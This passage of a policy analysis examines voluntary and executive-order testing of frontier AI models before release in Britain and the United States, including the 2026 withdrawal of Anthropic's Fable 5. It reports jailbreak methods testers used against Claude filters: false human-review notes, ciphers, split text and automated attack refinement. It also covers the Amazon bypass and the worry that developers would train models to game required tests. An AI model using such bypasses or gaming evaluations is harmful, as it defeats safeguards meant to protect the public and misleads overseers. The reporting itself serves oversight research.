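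Governments also had some power to act after a model's release. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and made it delete the models and data behind a racially biased system. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that the agency could use the same powers against developers of general-purpose models. Such an order can end a harmful practice, but it comes after people have been harmed, and it can't recall a model that others have already downloaded.

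### What developers did with the decision

One interviewee told the Ada Lovelace Institute that many companies ran evaluations without deciding beforehand which results would be acceptable or what they would do about a bad one. Executives then made a subjective judgement. The institute concluded that a model could fail an evaluation and still go on sale because of commercial pressure.

Several developers tried to fix this by setting limits in advance, in safety frameworks like those they promised in Seoul. Some interviewees thought the frameworks would make companies more accountable to their own staff. Others found the limits too vague and asked how an outsider could check whether a model had crossed one. Many believed the real test would come when a company's own evaluation meant it should halt a project. Some of them doubted that any company would do more than postpone a release.

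No developer is publicly known to have held back a release in 2024 or 2025 because of an institute's finding. OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned no such case in the accounts they published in September 2025.

Published accounts describe many repairs, and these are the best evidence for the voluntary approach. Anthropic let both institutes attack the filters protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. The testers found they could get a harmful request past an early version of the filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They also hid requests in ciphers and split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a longer passage. Later they built a program that automatically improved a weak attack until it worked on almost any request. No official had ordered the testing or the repairs, but Anthropic fixed the false-note weakness, improved its detection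 of disguised text, and was still working on the automated attack when it published its account.

Fixing weaknesses of this kind is better than banning the product, because the public gets a safer product and the regulator does not have to prove anything in court.

Repairing a filter costs a developer much less than giving up a launch, though. The developer can usually update the filter while the model stays on sale, and it has its own reasons to stop criminals from misusing the product. If testers found that a model was too dangerous to release with any available safeguard, the developer would have to give up months of revenue. Neither institute published such a finding in 2024 or 2025, so the repairs of those years do not show how a developer would have responded to one.

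### The pressure of competition

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a developer that takes part in a long government review ships later than a competitor that doesn't. Both work at law schools and support early review, so they are not exaggerating this disadvantage to oppose it. They were discussing a proposed review of up to 90 days, much longer than some of the tests developers allowed in 2025.

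The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees gave the more worrying example of a company that might, to win customers, open a model with dangerous biological abilities to more users than its own safety framework allowed. Some concluded that only a law binding every company could remove this temptation. OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time from months to days, which fits this account, although the company attributed the change to automation.

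Competitive pressure did not always stop companies from testing their models or holding them back. OpenAI and Anthropic spent engineers' time on government testing while competing with each other and with Google, which had no memorandum with the US government. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its own findings. Business customers also care about security, so a company selling an agent that attackers can hijack will lose some of them.

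Commercial interest should protect paying customers better than it protects strangers. A customer whose account is hijacked can leave, but the victim of an attack planned with a model's help may never have used the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued similarly in 2024 that companies preferred to test for performance and reputational risk rather than for harm to society. OpenAI's long collaboration with the UK government's AI institute is a partial counterexample, because it concerned biological weapons, which mainly endanger people who are not OpenAI's customers. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic could each decide how much time to give such work.

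Even a legal waiting period that bound every American developer would only reduce this pressure, because a developer abroad could still publish a model's weights during the wait.

### What testers may get only from volunteers

Testers given voluntary access may learn more than a regulator could by issuing orders. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to make engineers volunteer details that an outsider would not know to request. Anthropic gave the institutes unprotected versions of its models, the design of its safeguards, and a record of known weaknesses. It also showed testers the scores its filters gave each attempt, so they could see immediately whether an attack was getting closer to success. OpenAI built special configurations for the UK institute in response to earlier results.

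The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* gives a related reason to keep the UK institute out of regulation, warning that enforcement powers would threaten the UK institute's standing as a trusted and independent technical body. Engineers at AI companies may consult a lawyer before answering its questions if they expect their answers to be used as evidence against their employer.

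This is a serious objection to having one body both test and regulate models, but governments can give the jobs to separate bodies. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could demand access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when harm occurred, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In 2024 it had wanted the UK's AI testing institute to share the power to block releases. Under the new proposal, the testing institute could keep its working relationship with engineers while the regulator made the unwelcome decisions. Engineers would still be somewhat guarded if the testers had to pass their findings to the regulator.

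Companies did not always volunteer much access, either. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that testers usually could only send prompts to a model over the internet and could not examine its training data. The deeper access came about a year later, and only some companies are known to have given it. A law could guarantee a minimum level of access to every frontier model and leave companies free to offer more.

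Another advantage of voluntary terms is that they can change quickly. In July 2025 OpenAI and the US institute extended their work from testing models to attacking a finished product, without needing a new law. A statute listing particular tests would soon be out of date. To avoid this, the Tony Blair Institute proposed keeping technical details, including thresholds and terms of access, out of the main legislation and letting a well-resourced authority set them. The authority would also need enough staff to keep up with new releases. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein quote, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day review, all six could have been in the queue at once.

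A legal test can also give companies a stronger reason to cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that helped them pass emissions tests, and some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees feared that developers would train models to pass whatever test the law required. Keeping the tests secret, as the UK institute already does, reduces this problem but makes it harder for a company to challenge a refusal. An objection window is less vulnerable to cheating than a fixed pass mark because the regulator can investigate anything that worries it.

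### How Britain replaced voluntary drug review

Britain once ran a voluntary review of new medicines, and it worked well enough that some people fought to keep it. Before the 1960s, companies could sell new drugs in Britain with few legal restrictions. In November 1961 the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women had taken, caused severe birth defects.

Ministers decided not to wait for legislation before acting on drug safety. Lord Newton told the House of Lords that a new law on such a complex subject was bound to take time (Hansard, 1963). Two members of the expert group that proposed the voluntary scheme dissented, arguing that it would not meet the need.

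The Committee on Safety of Drugs began work in January 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, a professor of medicine. It had no legal powers, but the drug industry's two trade associations had promised that their members would seek the committee's advice, and abide by it, before testing a drug on patients or selling it (Hartley and Maynard, *The Costs and Benefits of Regulating New Product Development*, 1982). AI developers made no comparable promise in any published agreement.

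The committee was quick and informal. The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970) put the average time for a marketing decision at under three months. When one of the committee's medical staff saw a problem, he could telephone the company's medical director instead of waiting for the next meeting. Companies submitted 848 applications in 1969, according to Hansard (1972). Over a five-year period, companies accepted every recommendation from the committee and its successor for new warnings or limits on particular drugs already in use.

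The government legislated anyway, and Kenneth Robinson, the health minister, told Parliament in 1968 that the scheme had the industry's full support but that legal backing for the safeguards should not be delayed further (Hansard, *Medicines Bill*). The committee had reported that its lack of powers had not hampered it, and had asked for its arrangements to be made permanent in law. Robinson added that the bill would have been worse without four years of experience. According to Hartley and Maynard, critics had also complained that companies were not legally required to submit their drugs and that nobody was responsible for licensing and regularly inspecting factories.

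The Spectator thought the change was pointless, and suspected that Robinson was sticking to a position he had taken in opposition. Under the Medicines Act 1968, whose licensing system started in September 1971, companies needed a licence to sell a new drug, rather than being free to sell it if no one objected within a set period. The act protected applicants from arbitrary refusal by giving them 28 days to contest a committee's negative advice before the Medicines Commission and requiring the authority to state its grounds for any refusal.

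Hartley and Maynard surveyed major drug companies in 1980 and identified extra spending, extra staff and delays resulting from the law. They also discussed a return to a voluntary scheme. Their publisher, which the industry's trade association had founded, left open in the foreword whether that was politically practical. The law also left a gap, because about 36,000 products already on the market received licences automatically. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* dates the end of the review of these older drugs to 1990. A law on frontier models would have to treat models already on sale the same way or exempt them.

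Legal powers did not end cooperation either. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, describes the British government and domestic manufacturers as cooperating throughout these changes. That makes it less likely that testers must choose between legal powers and a company's help, although drug companies in the 1970s were not giving officials live access to their research.

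The drug scheme also counts against the view that only a statute can make review meaningful. For more than seven years, companies submitted new drugs to a committee with no legal power and followed its advice. They had promised to do so, the committee gave them a definite answer on each drug, and ministers were already preparing a law. The Spectator thought it was clear to the companies that defying the committee would lead to legislation. The AI agreements of 2024 and 2025 were weaker on all three points. Developers had not publicly promised to follow the institutes' advice, the institutes did not decide whether a model was fit for release, and legislation was becoming less likely.

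A promise to wait for the institutes' answer would therefore have brought voluntary testing much closer to an objection window, even without a law. Dunlop's committee had wanted Parliament to make the arrangement permanent, which a promise would not have done. Anthropic broke no law when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute, though eWeek reported that the decision caused concern in the British government.

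## How the agreements changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 both governments gave their institutes new names and a narrower purpose. In 2026 the US government announced that it had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed agreements with three more developers, and specified a number of days for its early access for the first time. No published text from either year commits a developer to wait for test results.

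### From safety to security

The UK government renamed its institute in February 2025 and announced a new agreement with Anthropic at the same time. UKTN's *UK government strikes deal with Anthropic to bring AI to public services* (2025) reported that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, described the change as a shift away from general questions. The government wanted the institute to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, called this a significant change of approach, but noted that the institute had aimed to tackle security risks such as AI-designed weapons from the start. The testers' work on hacking and biology continued much as before.

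The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the institute and made it the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI systems. He told it to evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. He also told it to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

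America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, put the institute in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers and with other agencies with expertise in weapons and hacking. It also assigned the institute to look for security flaws and foreign influence in Chinese models. The plan did not require developers to submit their models or observe a waiting period.

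The institute's staff went on testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although Axios had reported that the institute was expected to turn from AI safety to speeding AI up. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes both institutes as having moved slightly from "safety" towards "security". The change of word matters in practice because security officials are used to keeping their findings secret and have less reason to object to a model because of its effects on society, which the UK institute's 2023 founding paper had listed as a subject for testing.

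### The British memoranda of 2025

The American agreements stayed secret, but the UK published three memoranda of understanding with developers in 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed them with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. They deal mostly with public services, scientific research and investment, and testing takes up a few lines in each.

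In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which is worded more tentatively, work on risks "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Neither memorandum covers access to models before release.

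Google promised more in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), agreeing to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". Rishi Sunak had announced "early or priority access" in 2023, but the memorandum omits "early", so access on launch day would satisfy it. The memorandum runs for 36 months and, like the other two, is voluntary and not legally binding.

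Google DeepMind and the institute also launched a separate research memorandum that day. It covers joint work on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's economic effects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Google DeepMind (2025) listed access to its proprietary models among the things it would share, but said the purpose was to speed up research. Researchers studying how models reason can often use models already on sale rather than unreleased ones.

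The testers sometimes got much more than these documents promised. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute said Anthropic and OpenAI had given it the "in-depth model access" its work required, including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. The memoranda are therefore a poor guide to how well testing worked while relations were good. They are more useful for showing how little the British government could hold a company to if relations worsened.

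The agreements also combined testing with commercial plans. Google's memorandum with the government covered both access for the testers and a plan to explore a version of Gemini for government departments. DSIT included a clause under which taking part would neither help nor harm Google's bids for public contracts.

### The agreements of May 5, 2026

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements with the US institute. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so the total rose to five developers. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The department had renegotiated them to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

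The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after their public release. By then, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. NIST did not list the models or say how many it had tested before release. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The new terms supported testing in classified environments, whereas Lutnick's 2025 instructions had mentioned only unclassified evaluations.

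Staff from other parts of government could now take part in the testing. They gave regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts the institute convenes from several agencies. Nuclear or intelligence specialists can compare a model's answers with what they know about real weapons.

The announcement made it harder for a developer to complain that it was submitting models while its rivals were not, although NIST did not name Meta or Amazon. The announcement did not bring the arrangement much closer to an objection window. NIST described the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements" and announced no minimum testing period and no promise to hold a model back. The terms also had the "flexibility required to rapidly respond" to progress in AI, which might mean that officials and companies can change them without telling the public.

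A day earlier, news had emerged that the White House was considering stronger measures, including clearance of new models before release. The institute had a new director, Chris Fall. His predecessor, Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, had reportedly lost the job after four days.

### The 90-day draft

The White House drafted an executive order that month and planned a signing ceremony for Thursday, May 21. It invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft only the day before. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying there.

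President Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had been his adviser on AI, had called him to object. Frazier and Rozenshtein say the call was on Thursday morning, while Politico says it was on Wednesday night. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down, and that a voluntary system could become compulsory. Some reports gave a simpler reason, that the best-known chief executives could not attend.

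Other people close to the president wanted more oversight. Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to act on advanced models. Frazier and Rozenshtein say the group asked for mandatory testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the administration officials who wanted the order signed.

A draft executive order, which Gizmodo published in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days.

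This draft already called the framework voluntary and contained the same sentence ruling out a licensing requirement that appears in the signed order. The change between the two was therefore not a retreat from compulsory review, as people have sometimes described it. That description probably comes from earlier discussions inside the administration. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that officials had deliberated about making government approval mandatory. The order that Trump declined to sign on May 21 did not make review compulsory, and although officials may have written a compulsory version at some point, none appears to have become public.

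The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compared the two texts and found only one substantive difference, the cut from 90 days to 30. In one of the smaller changes, the signed order names the secretary of commerce among the officials to consult, while the draft named only the head of NIST.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Section 3 is the part on frontier models, and the official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 60 days to design "a voluntary framework with AI developers". Under this framework developers "would be able to" do three things:

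- ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before a planned release;
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days run up to the date when developers plan to release the models "to other trusted partners", though many summaries treat them as running up to the public launch. The draft used the same wording with a longer period. Davis Wright Tremaine also read it as referring to the release to partners, whereas Insurance Journal mentioned only the models' "release".

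The difference can amount to weeks. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to forty banks, utilities and software companies on September 1 and to sell it to everyone from October 1. The government could get the model on August 2 if the period is counted back from the partners' date, but would get it on September 1, the same day as the partners, if it is counted back from the public launch. The earlier date would give the government 60 days with the model before the public could buy it. The order does not set a length for the partners' stage, and it has no provision for a developer that wants to skip that stage and launch to everyone at once.

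The phrase "up to" makes thirty days a maximum in the order, whereas in the waiting periods for mergers and drug trials it is normally a minimum. A developer that hands over a model four days before the banks get it is still within the order's terms. The developer also chooses the release date from which the days are counted.

Section 3 gives no official the power to object when the time runs out. Under section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under section 5, nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if officials kept a model for 50 days.

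The order covers a narrower set of dangers than the institutes test for. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would fall outside the definition, although the US institute could still test it under its own agreements. The order does not name the institute, only its parent, NIST, which a month earlier had presented the institute as the industry's main point of contact. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the institute to play a meaningful part because of its expertise, but the most important decision, which models to cover, belongs to an intelligence agency.

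Later in June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had also told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked what the government meant to do with a model received 30 days early. He pointed out that when researchers report a flaw in a program, its maker can fix it, but a whole model isn't "directly actionable" in the same way. The provision on trusted partners partly answers his question, because defenders can use a model that is good at finding flaws to find them first. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software in about two months. The 30 days make more sense as a head start for people who repair software than as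 time to decide whether to release a model.

### Whether 30 days avoids a delay

Sacks supported the signed order and called the shorter period "a game changer" because it let American developers comply "without delaying new model releases". The delay formula, a + t − p, can test this claim. The government gets the model on day a and reviews it for t days, and p is now the number of days a developer needs to prepare the model for its trusted partners.

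| Days of preparation (p) | Day the government gets the model (a) | Delay with a 30-day review | Delay with a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 7 | 16 days | 76 days |
| 45 | 10 | None | 55 days |
| 45 | 40 | 25 days | 85 days |
| 120 | 10 | None | None |

Sacks's claim holds in the second case, but not for a developer that is in a hurry or submits its model late. A developer with four months of preparation would not have been delayed under either version. In general, a 30-day review causes no delay if the developer submits the model at least 30 days before it would otherwise be ready.

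Some developers can probably fit a 30-day review into their existing preparation time. Anthropic's staff got the first version of Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before the limited preview began. A 30-day review started within the first 12 of those days would have finished in time, while a 90-day review would have delayed the preview by at least 48 days. But OpenAI reportedly gave some testers less than a week in 2025, which suggests that its last stage of preparation could be much shorter than a month.

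The partners' stage can cause a further delay that Sacks did not mention. For the developer in the second row, the review ends on day 40. If that developer had planned to launch to the public on day 45 without a partners' stage, giving partners the model for two weeks after the review would delay the public launch by nine days, to day 54.

As written, though, neither version would have forced a delay, because both numbers were maximums and the scheme was optional. In his comparison, Sacks assumes that officials would ask for the full period and that companies would feel bound to agree. He had made much the same assumption when he warned that a voluntary review could become compulsory.

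### The framework of August 2026

The agencies' deadline was August 1. On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not describe its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, and the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

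The public's information comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered model is one that is closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The briefings did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The order left the threshold for hacking ability to a classified test, and officials share the results with developers "as appropriate".

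The order's definition is vague, but a developer can live with that because the order lets it ask whether a model is covered. However, a company planning a launch six months ahead cannot tell whether to allow time for a review. Theresa Payton, who was chief information officer at the White House under George W. Bush, said that nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". Some people in the industry complained that they had received little guidance, while others thought this was natural for a framework that officials meant to change as the technology developed.

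The framework does not cover open-weight models, and it reportedly includes an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials told the industry that they might add such models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. For now, the review excludes the releases that nobody can reverse, along with most of the strongest Chinese models, which are open-weight, though a voluntary scheme would hardly have reached those anyway. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that".

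American developers of open-weight models disagreed about whether the exemption helped them. It spares them a review, so they can release faster while they try to catch up with the leaders. But some feared that customers would prefer closed models, seeing them as approved by the government.

During a review of up to 30 days, the government stores the model in a high-security environment and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. These precautions address an obvious concern for the companies, which refused to give British officials their models' weights in 2023. Officials from different agencies carry out the review as a group, and no single office is in charge.

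Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan took the phrase to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework affects internal use, which most proposals for pre-release testing do not cover. Officials already had a reason to care about internal use. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between July 9 and July 13, 2026, and at least one of the models was unreleased.

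Such a limit would also undermine Sacks's formula, which depends on the developer continuing to work during testing. If engineers could not use the model for 30 days, they could not finish its safeguards during the review, and most of the review time would become delay.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers have good reason to want this, since results from an unfinished model, like the version of o1 they tested in 2024, may not hold for the product customers get. But when a company submits later, less of its release preparation can happen during the review. In the third row of the table, the developer submits a nearly finished model on day 40 of 45, and a 30-day review delays the release by 25 days. Officials can test a nearly final model without a long delay only if they finish well before the 30 days are up.

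It is unclear whether the framework counts the days from the same point as the order. Reporters who spoke to people at the briefings described a "pre-release" review but did not say whether that meant release to partners or to the public. The government has not published the framework's text, which would settle the question.

### The fight over the text

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in early August that only participating companies would see the framework's details. Defenders of this decision cited national security and said the document was still changing. The order provides for a classified test of hacking ability but does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified.

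Critics came from several political camps. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted oversight in a civilian agency where people could question it. Their complaint has merit even if the review is entirely voluntary, because a small AI company outside the briefings could not find out whether its next model was covered. In a merger, by contrast, a lawyer can read the statute and tell a client how long to wait and on what grounds the government may object.

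Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It wanted the scheme's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for it. The two sides agreed in September on producing key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, replied that it would withhold everything it had found.

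The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. There are 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24, which the government identified as its record on the legal authority for the scheme;
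- 28 emails and letters to AI developers, 46 pages in all, identifying trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release.

The 28 messages in the index date from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they had finished the framework. The government withheld the names partly because it had derived them from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. Apparently a developer sends in a list of customers and officials reply with the names they have cleared. Under the order, developers and the government would "collaborate" on choosing partners, but the index suggests that officials made the final decision on at least some names.

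The government justified withholding the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified information. This justification seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless the document was classified afterwards or only in part. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### Whether British testers may see American models

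The reporting in August left open whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

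Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers. It said that only a set of US organisations had access to the model, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had not had access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, though Stan names only Mythos 5.1.

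The *Telegraph* reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Developers could again give the British institute early access without displeasing the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

No published American text forbids a developer from sharing a model with the UK. The nondisclosure requirements mentioned in the order are conditions on the US government's own access and protect the developer's secrets. They might limit what American testers can tell their British colleagues. The two governments signed a technology agreement in 2025, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which planned for the institutes to exchange staff and work together on measuring models and understanding the most advanced capabilities. The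 White House evidently made its request despite this agreement.

The unpublished framework might contain a restriction. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this among the unknowns on October 13, two days after the reported reversal. A rule could put American testers first without excluding the British. In the earlier example, the UK institute could receive the model on September 1, when the partners did, and have a month before the public launch. If the developer skipped the partners' stage, or the US review ran until launch day, the British would have no time to test the model before launch.

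The British government's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention access before release, so the government could not claim that a company had broken a promise during the 17 days between the two reports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give the institute the power to compel such access.

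## The releases that the US government stopped or slowed in 2026

The executive order of June 2, 2026 gave officials no power to stop a release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had been out for three days. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of customers at the government's request. The framework the order called for was not due until August, so neither company had written rules to plan by.

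### Testing before the launch of Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. All customers could use Fable 5, but when its filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 lacked the hacking filters, and only Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes some of the outside testing. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK institute made progress towards one "within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic did not say how long that window was or whether it had blocked the institute's line of attack before launch.

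US officials tested the model too. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic did not break down the total, so the government's share is unclear.

According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government the planned launch date several times, and the government did not object. If the law had given the government a fixed period to object, that silence would have cleared the launch, but here it had no legal effect. Sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new executive order. But Trump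 had signed the order only a week before the launch, and a 30-day review would have had to start on May 10, more than three weeks before the signing.

### From a warning to an export order

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon's reason for testing the model is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, officials were still gathering evidence on Fable 5 after it had gone on sale.

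Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. Politico reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei that this was a bad decision.

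At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Violations would bring financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5.

Americans also lost access because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials may have expected this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls to do it. Officials had asked for a complete withdrawal a few hours before they sent the letter, which supports that reading.

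### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown described in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

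Mayer Brown considered both uses new. The department had never treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for basing a worldwide ban on that worry.

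Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that Lutnick had not consulted other departments through a formal review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic complied. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. As with the FDA's holds on drug trials, the government could act first, and anyone who disagreed had to bring a challenge.

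### The charge of recklessness and Anthropic's answer

A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously, and claimed it had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that officials acted reluctantly after Amodei refused their request to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes another senior official, who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

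A source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this to Fox Business. The source said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the source, the executives had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything.

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down and that it was still up when the letter arrived. Whether leaving it up was reckless depends largely on what Amazon had found. Fox Business reported that the workaround unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the workaround had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. In Anthropic's tests, older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws as Fable 5 had.

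The little independent evidence favours Anthropic on this technical point. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She added that the researchers had got the kind of help that people defending computer systems need. Anthropic had given her the report, but she could still have criticised the company. According to Anthropic, the US institute tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

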